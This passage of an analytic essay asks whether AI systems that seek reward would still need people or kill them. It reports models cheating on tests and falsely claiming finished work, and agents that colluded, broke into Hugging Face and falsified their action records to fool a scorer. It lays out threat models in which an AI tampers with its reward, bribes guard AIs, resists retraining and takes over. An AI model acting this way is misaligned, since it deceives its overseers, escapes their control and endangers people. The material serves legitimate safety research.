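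When METR counted these attempts as failures, it estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 40 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate was more than 270 hours. When it excluded them, the estimate was 71 hours, but the range ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because too little evidence remained on the longest tasks. METR did not consider any of these figures robust, and it noted that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

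METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so visible, because monitoring that catches cheating might also catch more dangerous tendencies. It said it could become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, since they might have learned to hide it. OpenAI had told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

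Models seem to cheat mostly when honest work fails. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) gave coding models 20 tasks from three large software projects, with three attempts at each, and removed every copy of the answer from their computer. Nearly every model searched for one anyway. The searches were concentrated on the hardest problems and rare on easy ones. Gui had chosen tasks hard enough to provoke this behaviour, so it would be much less frequent in everyday programming.

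Gui thinks models learned this shortcut in earlier training, where they could actually find the answers. If so, the searching may be a habit rather than a plan to get a high score, much as Turner would expect. Such a habit could still lead a model to prefer an answer it found to one it worked out, but it would give the model no particular interest in whoever checked the answer.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026, describes similar problems in work that is harder to check. One of its researchers used Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 models on long and difficult projects. The models often skipped the hardest parts of a task, claimed to have finished, and wrote reports that made the work look complete. A second AI used to review the work sometimes accepted these reports as accurate. Yet when asked directly whether they had followed all the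 instructions, the models typically admitted at once that they had not.

The researcher suggests that these models try to appear successful, but attributes most of the behaviour to a mix of learned habits rather than a coherent bad goal. This is one person's experience, and the researcher expects the problems to be less common in ordinary programming, where a person works closely with the AI. They thought the problems were about 70% likely to be greatly reduced within a year, but expected similar behaviour to persist on tasks that even experts find very hard to check.

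### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

The most serious known case began in July 2026, when OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated from the others, to work on a test of hacking skill. Hundreds of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR researchers and Redwood Research's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), says that roughly 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of these joined the attack.

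The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Stealing answers seems to have mattered less. About 30% to 40% of the tasks may have been impossible to complete in the intended way, and many of the agents had such tasks and were looking for a general way to get a passing score. They already had a way to produce the answers the test required, but they held back because they expected the scorer to check the record of their actions and disqualify any agent that had cheated.

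The agents were wrong about this. The investigators understood that OpenAI had used no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by handing in the answers they already had. Their mistake about how they were scored matters for the argument from need, which assumes that a system knows its score depends on living people.

Some agents also falsified parts of the record of what they had done. The investigators found this in about 7% of the transcripts, all in small tests. When agents gave reasons for wanting to alter the record, the reasons always concerned the automated scorer, not people. Falsifying the record is a way of tampering with the measurement channel, which fits the claim that a system may prefer a good measurement to a good result.

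Some agents took risks that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the attempt would give the others useful information. They often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical, but joined in because they thought it would help the group. So not every agent was simply pursuing its own score. OpenAI had trained agents to cooperate in some situations, which may explain this behaviour, but the investigators did not examine how it arose.

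About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so the incident is weak evidence of how often ordinary products behave this way. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

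A program did all the scoring in this test, so the agents' scores didn't depend on anyone staying alive. The same was true of the coding models that METR and Gui tested. The chatbots depended on ratings from people or simulated people, but nobody gave them a choice between keeping their raters alive and getting the same ratings without them.

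## Whether people no longer needed for the reading would be killed

A hospital system that can write its own satisfaction scores no longer needs patients, but that alone gives it no reason to kill them. People have no use for most beetles, but kill them mainly when protecting stored grain or clearing forests for farmland. Similarly, the system would kill people only if they got in its way or if it destroyed what they need to live.

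People could get in the AI's way by switching it off or reconnecting the real surveys. They also take up energy, land and materials that it could use. Even if it had nothing to gain from their deaths, it might build on such a scale that the planet became too hot to live on. The danger of being switched off follows most directly from tampering, because an AI with a false reading could lose that reading when people find out. Almost any powerful AI with large plans could compete with people for resources or kill them by accident.

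### The reward and what it stands for

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in detail that tampering ends in disaster. They consider an agent that must learn its goal from its rewards. When developers send a large reward to indicate that they like the state of the world, the agent may conclude that they liked the sending of the reward, and no observation can refute this.

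Michael Cohen uses an imaginary box to explain the problem in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. The box displays a number between 0 and 1 that always accurately measures how good the world is, so nobody has to worry about choosing a bad proxy. A camera reads the display, and software passes the number to the agent as its reward. The agent tries to work out what determines that reward. It could be the number on the box or the number the camera reads. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, both hypotheses fit everything the agent has experienced.

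The agent can test its hypotheses about its reward by holding a paper with a 1 written on it in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.6 and the agent receives a reward of 1, the hypothesis that its reward is the number on the box is wrong. From then on, the agent's best plan is to control what the camera sees.

Developers might try to prevent this by holding up the paper themselves during training and pressing a button to mark those rewards as void. Cohen replies that the agent could then suppose its reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. That hypothesis is only slightly more complicated than the earlier one and fits the training data just as well. He thinks developers might be able to add complications until the agent never considers the camera, and he wants researchers to find out whether that is reasonable.

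The same ambiguity arises when the reward comes from a person. Cohen describes someone at a computer entering how satisfied they are. An agent convinced that its reward depended on this person's satisfaction would have to keep them alive, and it might avoid taking over the world because that would upset them. An agent that had learned that its reward depended on the number typed into the computer would need only the keyboard. The first agent would therefore have this reason to keep the person alive only until it tried typing a number itself and saw that the reward followed the number.

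### Six assumptions

Cohen needs six assumptions to get from this ambiguity to a catastrophe:

1. The agent is at least as good as humans at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, so it will pay a small price for information that will be useful later.
3. It does not start out thinking that the intended source of reward is far more plausible than the camera.
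4. Experiments cost little compared with what it could gain from them.
5. Some course of action open to it would give it lasting control of its reward.
6. It can beat less capable opponents when winning is possible.

Cohen defends the first by imagining an agent that plays one new video game after another. To do well, the agent has to work out what earns points in each game, and many valuable jobs similarly require learning the goal along the way. This argument is also part of his answer to Turner, who argued that training need not produce agents that aim at reward. Cohen doubts that an agent could collect far more reward than any person without trying to.

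His answer is persuasive for an agent guided only by a score, but less so for an assistant that gets its instructions in plain language. Even a video-game player may watch the score only to learn how to win, and so see no point in editing it.

Cohen has designed an agent that violates the second assumption, though he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it. The third fails for a chess program, which would never test a theory about Earth, a computer and the people who run it, because "I get reward for winning" is much simpler. But an AI that runs hospitals must already model computers and databases, and the idea that its reward comes from a database adds little to that model. The fourth fails for a short-sighted agent, because an experiment would take up too much of the time over which it maximises reward.

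The last two assumptions are about power, and they do not seem to hold yet. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report as saying that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. Axios adds that they would have to get much better at planning far ahead, evading oversight and resisting shutdown.

Cohen does not expect moderately advanced agents to cause a smaller version of the same disaster. People would switch off an agent that did anything alarming, so an agent seeking long-term reward would not tamper with its reward until people could no longer stop it. If so, there might be little warning. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did not wait that long, which suggests that real systems may give more warning than ideal ones would.

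### A fortress around the reward

An agent that satisfied all six assumptions would seize control of its reward and then protect it. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a summary of the research, describes a hypothetical agent that earns reward when its camera detects a smiling person. The agent glues a photograph of a smiling person over the lens. It can still plan as well as before, and it might kill anyone who could remove the photograph.

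Even after killing those people, the agent would face other threats to its reward, such as a comet that might hit the camera. Its reward is already as high as it can go, but it can always use more energy to make the reward a little more likely to stay there. People dislike wasting energy, but Cohen says it is unclear how developers would build that attitude into an agent that only maximises reward. The agent would therefore put all the energy it could get into protecting the source of its reward. People need some of that energy to grow food, so in this part of the argument they starve, even if the agent no longer regards them as a threat.

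An interviewer asked why the agent wouldn't just change a line of its own code, which sounds much easier than conquering the world. Cohen answered that people would notice and shut the agent down the next day, so it would have to take over anyway to make the change last.

Cohen is also pessimistic about using other AI systems as guards. If the guards wanted reward too, a much more advanced agent could offer to take over the world and give them all the maximum reward forever if they stayed quiet. Two equally powerful agents could make a similar bargain, since a defence against comets would protect both their rewards. Developers could reward one agent solely for thwarting the other, but he thinks this would be unstable because either side might need only one lasting advantage.

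This reasoning assumes that the guards, like the agent they are guarding against, maximise long-term reward. A guard that cared only about its current task would gain nothing from a promise of endless reward, and one that cared about people would have a reason to refuse it. Cohen's argument therefore shows only that adding more long-term reward-maximisers does not make people safe.

### When people's ratings stop being useful

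Cotra reaches a similar conclusion by considering an AI company instead of an ideal agent. She assumes that companies race to build the most powerful models they can, that training on human feedback across many kinds of task eventually produces a model that can do scientific research by itself, and that developers make sure models behave well from day to day but take only basic precautions against a takeover. She uses the first and third assumptions to work out what would happen if nobody did better, without claiming that companies will be so reckless or careless. If all three hold, she thinks a takeover is more likely than not.

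The company eventually releases many copies of Alex, her imaginary model that appears safe while people are in control, and these copies rapidly advance science and technology. People still reward Alex when things seem to be going well, but they understand less and less of what it is doing. Alex can now also get reward by falsifying records, threatening the people who give the rewards, or editing the rewards directly and preventing anyone from changing them back.

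Cotra thinks taking permanent control would eventually serve Alex better than pleasing people, whether Alex wants reward or something else, because control would help it pursue almost any goal. Alex would then defend itself against people who tried to regain power, "including by eliminating them". Punishing an early attempt to take control might only teach Alex to be more patient.

Cotra's Alex treats people as dangerous because they might take back control. It could kill them to prevent that, but it could also confine them or keep them away from computers and weapons. Cotra describes Alex as powerful enough to "kill, enslave, or forcibly subdue" humanity. A takeover would very likely curtail humanity's future, but whether people survived would depend on how much safer their deaths would make the AI and what else it cared about.

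### What a little more safety is worth

Cohen says that his agent would act to increase its chance of keeping maximum reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. In other words, the risk of losing the reward falls from one in a million to one in ten million. If we count perfect reward over the whole period as 1 and losing it as 0, the agent gains

0.000001 − 0.0000001 = 0.0000009

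which is equivalent to about eleven months of reward spread over a million years. A maximiser with no other aim would take it, however many people died as a result, because their deaths do not appear anywhere in the calculation.

Any loss that does appear in the calculation could easily be larger than this gain. Suppose an attack that killed everyone would secure the gain, but had a one in 100,000 chance of going wrong and making the agent lose all future reward. The expected loss would be 0.00001, about eleven times the gain, so the agent would be better off leaving people alone. It might find a safer method later, but even a pure maximiser has to consider whether starting a war is more dangerous than living with people who are already close to harmless.

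People would be in more danger soon after a takeover, when they still had a real chance of reversing it. If they had a 1% chance of restoring the true reading, removing that risk would be worth 0.01 to the AI, about eleven thousand times as much as the gain in Cohen's example. An attack with a one in 100,000 chance of failure would then look well worthwhile.

The time horizon matters too. An agent that cared about only one year of reward would give up at most about 28 seconds of reward for the same reduction in risk, so it would reject any plan that interrupted its reward for a minute.

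Even a very weak competing aim could protect people. If an agent valued people's survival at one hundred-thousandth of what it valued perfect reward for a million years, their survival would still be worth about eleven times the gain from reducing the risk to one in ten million. Once the risk was that low, using all the remaining resources in the universe could add at most 0.0000001 to the agent's score. Cohen's agent uses everything anyway because it has no other aim, and his conclusion depends heavily on that assumption.

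*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues more generally that a sufficiently capable AI tends to cause a catastrophe if it pursues a fixed objective defined by outcomes. The paper proves this under certain conditions in which simple or random behaviour would be safe. It also finds that limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and produces valuable results. The result concerns catastrophe rather than extinction. Because it applies only if the objective stays fixed, it gives people a reason to keep the power to correct an AI's objective.

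### Aims that are cheap to satisfy

Capping the reward is not enough, because Cohen's agent already has a capped reward and still fortifies its camera to become more certain of getting it. An agent would have to be satisfied with a good enough chance of getting the reward. If it stopped seeking more certainty once it was 99.9999% sure, the extra security in Cohen's example would be worth nothing to it, but it might still harm people while reaching that level of confidence.

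In 2026, AI safety researchers proposed that developers make use of aims like this by finding out which unintended wishes a model has and granting those that are easy to satisfy. A model that wanted high scores, for example, would get nearly full marks on every task unless the developers caught it undermining their control. A small bonus for good work would give it a reason to keep trying. The researchers compare such wishes to hunger, which does not make people dangerous as long as they can eat without stealing.

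Guaranteeing the model a high score would discourage a takeover, just as paying well for honest work discourages forgery. If the developers guaranteed it 99% of the best possible score, and a failed takeover would leave it with nothing, it would need more than a 99% chance of success to gain from trying.

The model would have to believe that the developers would keep their promise, and the developers would have to identify its wishes correctly. Satisfying its harmless wishes could also leave it freer to pursue a more ambitious aim that it had kept hidden. Even supporters of this proposal do not expect it to work indefinitely, because an AI vastly more powerful than humanity could be confident of taking over. The proposal might give developers time to build safer systems, but it would not give a system that had already taken over any reason to spare people.

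### Soares and Christiano on indifference

Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an AI completely indifferent to humans might still want what they use, because it can always use more resources. Living things contain energy, and burning them would let the AI carry out its plans slightly sooner. Soares recalls, though he hasn't checked the figure for years, that burning everything alive on a square metre of land yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight there. Starting sooner might let the AI's space probes reach galaxies that would otherwise have moved out of range.

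People often object that the sun has far more energy than living things do. Soares replies that the AI can take both. It would harvest living things as long as they yielded more energy than it took to collect them. Enclosing the sun in solar collectors would also kill people, because the Earth would freeze.

Soares's other argument is that people who have built one superintelligence could build another. The first would have little to fear from humans themselves, but a rival they built might threaten it. Soares thinks killing everyone would be easier than monitoring them forever. He also doesn't expect trade to protect people, because a capable enough AI could take them apart and use their atoms to make better trading partners. Horses became much less common after the car arrived, and many of those that remain are alive because some people like horses.

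In a reply beneath the essay, Christiano accepted that a takeover could well kill billions, but put the chance at about 50% rather than 99%. He objected that Soares had not said how much the AI would gain by killing people. He guessed that it would increase the AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. The main disadvantage of sparing people would be slower growth, because industry expanding at full speed would wreck the climate. He thought keeping the Earth habitable would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year.

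With so little at stake, even very weak preferences would decide whether people were killed. Christiano pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people spend far more on protecting the environment and on honouring gods they doubt exist. He expected an AI's preferences to be messy, as human ones are, and saw no good reason to be confident that it would care nothing for the civilisation that created it.

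He also thought a powerful AI could deal with the risk of a rival using very few resources. Another commenter suggested that the AI could assign several superintelligent police to every human. This would take few resources compared with feeding the humans, and the police could use the technology the AI already used everywhere else. If that is right, the risk that people restore the true reading gives the AI a reason to guard them, but not to kill them once it is secure.

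Christiano had other reasons for staying at 50%. Several AIs might fight each other, and a few days' lead could matter enormously to one of them even if it made no difference to the total. A weak AI might kill people during a takeover because it had no other reliable way to stop them resisting. An AI might also want something incompatible with human life, such as turning the Earth into a giant data centre. He thought each of these was more likely than an indifferent AI killing people for their resources.

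Soares answered that he had only meant to explain what a wholly indifferent AI would do. He did not expect long fights over resources, because he thought a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something like humans, but he expected it to build an improved imitation of them, which he did not count as survival. He compared this to people who set out to preserve nature but might also remove the suffering of wild animals, and end up with something very different from what they started with.

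The disagreement is therefore mostly about what an AI with slight concern would care about. Christiano's figures are guesses, but they suggest that an AI that cared about people even a little would be unlikely to kill everyone for resources alone. Soares's reply is most worrying for an AI trained on human approval, because it might come to value the approval rather than the people. Something like the approving creatures in *AI 2027* could then satisfy it after everyone was dead.

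### Estimates of deaths after a takeover

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, about half of the people alive would die on average, with about a 25% chance of extinction. He calls the notes low-effort and very speculative. They cover misaligned AIs of every kind, so the figures may not apply to one that took over to protect a false reading.

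| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die, including the cases of extinction |
| The takeover itself, if industry does not cause extinction | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |
| AIs that want people dead or drastically altered | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |

Industrial expansion could kill people through competition for resources or by accident. AIs might boil the oceans with waste heat or take the planet apart for materials. Greenblatt agrees with Soares that this would kill everyone if the AIs had no motive to prevent it, but he agrees with Christiano that preventing it would mean giving up very little. He thinks keeping people physically alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and lose the AIs well under a billionth of the resources they would eventually control.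 They could lose even less by destroying the natural world and keeping people in shelters.

Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. They might care a little about people themselves, or expect a reward from someone who does, such as an alien civilisation they meet later. He includes deals with beings the AIs could never contact, in which each side does what the other would want because it expects the other to reason the same way.

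Greenblatt puts the chance that a slight motive would not be enough at about 20%. Impatient AIs might refuse to wait even a month, though they would also be less interested in a long campaign to take over. Competing AIs might be unable to wait. An AI might also fail to act on the motive, as people and organisations often neglect things they would quite like to do. An 85% chance that a slight motive exists and an 80% chance that it is enough give a chance of about 70% that both are true. Greenblatt raises this to about 75% because some AIs might care a great deal, or have no wish to expand quickly.

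Slight concern would do much less to protect people during the takeover itself. If killing most of them made success noticeably more likely, an AI would spare them only if it cared about them a great deal. Greenblatt thinks a takeover could kill almost nobody or more than half of humanity. He expects more deaths if the AIs are weaker, because they would find it harder to win without killing, and failed attempts could also be deadly. But an AI might need human allies for a while, which would give it a reason to avoid killing people.

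His definition of death includes changing people into something very different without their informed consent, for example by rewiring everyone's brains to approve of the AI. Part of his figure for extinction may therefore describe curtailment.

A reader who commented on the notes accepted most of this reasoning but thought there was at most a 10% to 15% chance that AIs would care even slightly. They saw only about a 1% chance that training would leave an AI with the right kind of concern, because developers who could achieve that would probably have prevented the takeover. If some trace of the developers' intentions survived, the reader expected the result to be crude simulations of humans praising the AI all day.

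Greenblatt's result depends heavily on this number. Replacing his 85% with 12.5%, while keeping his 20% chance of failure, lowers the chance that a slight motive exists and is sufficient from about 70% to 10%. Nobody has measured how much a system capable of taking over would care about people. The closest experiments on current models test what training on human approval makes a model value.

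## Replacing people's answers with predictions of them

A hospital's AI system could stop needing patients without forging a survey or fighting anyone for control. Its developers might decide that asking patients for feedback is slow and expensive, train a model to predict what each patient would say, and use the predictions as the reward. Much of AI training already uses predictions of human feedback as the reward.

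### Actual and predicted reports

If the hospital's proxy is the average of the scores that patients enter, somebody has to be alive to enter them. The proxy could instead be the average of predicted reports, which are a model's estimates of what patients would say. The model needs only patients' records to make these estimates, so it would score a patient who died last night, or a thousand invented patients, unless someone had programmed it to check that patients were real and alive.

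The second premise of the argument from need, that the reading depends on living people's reports, is therefore false when a model predicts those reports. The model learned from answers that people gave in the past. Developers could call either the reported or the predicted number "patient satisfaction", and the two might agree closely for years.

The argument from disapproval can still apply when predictions replace people's answers. A model that has learned from human judgements would presumably predict that people would hate a plan to kill them. Christiano's system that chooses plans with acceptable videos relies on such a prediction. People would then be safe because the system predicted their objections, even though it no longer needed their answers.

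This protection depends on what information the model uses. Suppose it predicts satisfaction from waiting times and the number of nurses per patient. In a hospital with one patient and a hundred nurses, both figures would be excellent, so the model might predict a score of 10 whatever had happened to everyone else. Real patients would have noticed what happened, but the model has no information about it. A system that searches for high predicted scores is likely to find mistakes like this.

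### How developers moved from human raters to AI judges

Developers now get rewards from several sources, which differ in what they require of people.

| Source of the reward | What people contribute | Does each reward need a person's judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings used directly | A judgement of each answer | Yes |
| Reward model | A stock of past comparisons | No |
| AI feedback | Written principles | No |
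| Automatic checks | Tasks and ways to mark them | No |
| Rubrics scored by a model | Criteria, or examples for a model that writes them | No |

A reward model is a model that developers train to predict people's ratings. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), by Christiano and colleagues, describes how to train one on a person's choices between pairs of short clips of a system's behaviour. Developers later used the same approach for chatbots, with people comparing written answers. So even in ordinary training on human feedback, most of the feedback is predicted, and people give more only when developers want new comparisons.

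In 2022, Anthropic used a model to make some of the comparisons that people had been making, in a method it called Constitutional AI. People wrote a list of principles, and the model judged which of two answers followed them better. Anthropic still relies on written values. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a news article about its 2026 model Claude Opus 5, reports that the company fine-tuned the model to follow a constitution.

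Automatic checks spread next, with programs testing whether code runs correctly or whether the answer to a mathematical problem matches a known solution. *RubricHub* (2026) points out that this works only for tasks with a clear right answer, which excludes most advice and writing. For those, developers increasingly use a rubric, a list of criteria such as accuracy and tone that another model applies to each answer. *JudgmentBench* (2026) names rubrics and comparisons between answers as the two dominant kinds of feedback where automatic checks don't work. The drawback of rubrics, according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), is that the reward depends heavily on how good the scoring model is.

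AI models can do nearly all of this without people. In an experiment in *Rubricon* (2026), one model wrote rubrics for 1,204 health questions, and another trained on them. Experts set the standard for the test by writing rubrics for 500 further questions, but an AI model scored all the answers, both in training and in the test.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) asked three ordinary users, rather than experts, to compare answers, and used their judgements only as "an auxiliary sanity check". In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), one model writes rubrics and another uses them to judge answers. Both models earn reward when the second model's judgement matches a preference that was already recorded.

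These are research projects, and leading companies say less about their own methods. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists preference data for reinforcement learning among the training data for Claude Opus 5, along with text written by other models and chats that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down or had otherwise agreed to share. It doesn't state how much of each was used, or whether people or models supplied the preferences. So users' ratings still had some part in training a leading model in 2026, but we can't tell how large a part.

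### How well models predict survey answers

Researchers have tested predicted reports most directly by using language models as survey respondents. A digital twin is a language model that is given a long record of one person's answers and then answers new questions as that person. *ExploraTwin, a Non-Profit Research Platform for Digital Twin Simulations* (2026) says that twins could let a researcher survey a whole panel almost instantly at a small fraction of the usual cost, but that their performance so far is mixed.

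Early results looked impressive. One project asked 2,058 Americans more than 500 questions each and built a twin of every participant. The twins predicted answers they had not seen with about 72% accuracy. That was about 88% of the rate at which people gave the same answers when asked again, which implies that people repeated their own answers about 82% of the time.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the same participants to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from hiring algorithms to misinformation, and gave the twins the same questions. A twin's accuracy on a question was 1 minus the distance between its answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale's range. If the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answered 6, the twin scored 0.833.

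| What the model knew about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| Demographic details only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, with no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The correlation measures how well the twins predicted who would answer higher or lower than other people, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match. The twins' accuracy of 75% is only 12 points above the 63% that random answers score. Adding hundreds of a person's own answers to a few demographic facts barely raised the model's accuracy, though it did improve the correlation.

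The twins' averages were also off, typically by about a third of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people's answers vary. Peng and colleagues calculate that these averages are about as accurate as averaging ten real people's answers. They found that the twins differed too little from each other, relied on stereotypes, represented some groups better than others, showed ideological bias and reasoned more rationally than people do.

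Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) asked whether twins could at least make up for a few missing respondents in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* They reconstructed 12 psychology experiments from the same dataset. In one, on how the wording of a choice affects people, the average effects looked reasonably close, at 0.76 for people and 0.94 for twins, but the correlation between individual people and their twins was 0.003 after allowing for which wording they saw. In another experiment, the twins responded in the opposite direction from people.

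If a study had recruited only 90% of the people it planned for, the twins could not have made up for the missing 10% in any of the 12 cases. Even under ideal conditions, a study using the most informative twins would still have needed about 93% as many people.

Those twins ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small and now old model, so Wang and colleagues also tested newer ones. They asked models to predict how far Democrats and Republicans exaggerate each other's hostility, an easier task because it depends directly on party. The true gaps ranged from about 24 to 38 points. GPT-4.1-mini's predictions were off by 45 points on average and GPT-5.4's by 23. GPT-5.4 was still poor at predicting individuals. When the researchers used 500 human answers to correct its predictions, the average error fell below 4 points.

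This is strong evidence that the twins tested so far cannot replace individual people. It is less reassuring about a hospital system that optimises an average, because such a system doesn't need to identify which patients are unhappy. A few hundred answers corrected most of the error in the average, so an accurate average might require only a small panel of people, or an even smaller one with better models, which would leave almost everyone else unprotected.

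### What a question is worth

A system that wants to choose what people really prefer has a reason to ask them whenever it might be wrong. Suppose it must choose between two treatments for a patient, and the wrong choice costs 10 points. If its predictor is wrong 5% of the time, a perfectly reliable answer from the patient saves an average of

0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points

If the predictor is wrong only 0.1% of the time, the same answer saves 0.01 points. Asking also loses points, because it delays treatment and may mean waking the patient. If it loses 0.05 points, the system should ask when its error rate is 5% but stop asking once the rate falls below 0.5%.

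A low average error rate can hide a few cases in which the system can only guess. Suppose it makes a thousand decisions, of which 998 are certain and two are coin-tosses. It will make one mistake on average, so its error rate is 0.1%, but a question about either of the two hard cases is worth 5 points. A sensible system would ask only about those two. Christiano and colleagues used this idea in their 2017 method. They trained several predictors of human preference and showed people the clips on which the predictors disagreed most, as *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) explains.

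So even a very accurate predictor might leave people some questions to answer. But the hospital's question matters only because a patient will get the right or wrong treatment. A system that cares about that already has a reason to keep the patient alive. Being unsure what the patient would have liked won't give a reason to a system that doesn't care.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses similar reasoning to work out when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is uncertain what that is. It can carry out a plan at once, bypassing the person's control; switch itself off; or propose the plan and let the person decide whether to stop it.

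Suppose there is a 95% chance that the plan benefits the person by 10 points and a 5% chance that it sets her back 10 points. Acting at once is worth 9 points on average, and the robot switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits and she always judges correctly, she will stop the plan exactly when it is harmful, so waiting is worth 9.5 points. Waiting is therefore worth 0.5 points more than acting at once, the same as the value of the question to the patient.

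In general, if U is the plan's value to the person and E is an average over what the robot thinks U might be, the benefit of waiting for a person who judges perfectly is

Δ = E(max(U, 0)) − max(E(U), 0)

This is never negative. It is positive if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad, and zero if the robot is certain.

Real people make mistakes. Suppose the person makes the wrong decision 1% of the time, whether the plan is good or bad.

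| Chance that the plan is harmful | Act at once | Wait for someone who is always right | Wait for someone who is wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 | 9.5 | 9.4 |
| 0.1% | 9.98 | 9.99 | 9.89 |

The robot should let either person decide when it is 95% sure of its plan. At 99.9%, it does better by ignoring the person who sometimes makes mistakes, because she is more likely to stop a good plan than a bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should obviously not let the toddler switch it off.

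Developers cannot solve this by making the robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the excess uncertainty makes the robot less useful, especially when it has many options. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a fine balance between too little uncertainty about an irrational person's wishes, which gives the robot less reason to defer, and too much, which makes it inefficient.

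The game also assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. A good predictor of people's answers would be such a source, so better prediction weakens this reason for deferring.

Losing that reason would be less dangerous in the game than in most of the cases above. The robot's goal is to do what is good for the person, so it still tries to help her when it stops listening to her. A system that pursues high predicted scores doesn't have that goal.

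### When people change their minds

A natural reply is that predictions go out of date as people's tastes change and new treatments appear. A model trained on last decade's answers would make wrong predictions about today's patients. Suppose a predictor is wrong 0.1% of the time now, and changing preferences add one percentage point a year to its error rate. After five years it is wrong 5.1% of the time, and a reliable answer is again worth about half a point. A system whose goal was to keep its predictions accurate indefinitely would then seem to always need people.

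It is hard to know how fast this would happen. In the twin project, people matched their earlier answers only about 82% of the time, but some of the mismatch probably came from carelessness or mood rather than a change of mind. The correction with 500 answers suggests that fresh data need not come from many people. A system might also make people easier to predict by giving everyone the same routine and no new experiences, much as Hobson's weather forecaster freezes the Earth.

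The reply also depends on the system trying to match living people's answers. If the system is instead trying to maximise the predicted score, a high prediction counts as success whether or not anyone would agree with it. Any errors the predictor makes about people don't affect that success, so asking people has no value to the system, however high the error rate.

Such a system could even have reason to avoid new answers, because developers would use them to change the predictor. Everitt and colleagues found that an agent that judges the future by its current reward function may resist changes to that function. A hospital system of this kind might block new surveys to keep anyone from retraining a predictor that gave its plans high scores. An agent that cared about the scores future predictors would give might welcome retraining, but it would want the new answers to come from people who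 were easy to please.

Developers can avoid much of this by regularly collecting new answers and retraining the predictor, whether or not doing so serves the system's objective. People then remain part of the process only because developers require it. If developers could no longer enforce that requirement, the need for fresh data would not protect anyone from a system that could meet its objective with the old predictor.

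### Rewards from what happens to people

Some researchers want to train AI on measured results instead of human judgements or predictions of them. The best-known proposal is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver, who worked on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. They object that raters usually judge an AI's advice before anyone has tried it. An AI trained on such judgements cannot discover a strategy better than its raters realise.

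One proposed alternative is to use "grounded" rewards, which come from the effects of the AI's actions. A health assistant could learn from its user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity. People's reports could also count if they came after the event. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it was good, while an expert who has only read the recipe has to guess. These measurements and reports have to come from an actual person, whereas a predicted report does not.

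Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network could select which measurements to reward, depending on what the user wants. For "improve my fitness" it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. The network would then adjust the mixture based on how satisfied the user reported being, so a small amount of human feedback could guide a lot of independent learning. If an AI were making too many paperclips, signs of human concern could change its reward "before paperclip production consumes all of the Earth's resources". Silver and Sutton add that nothing guarantees perfect alignment.

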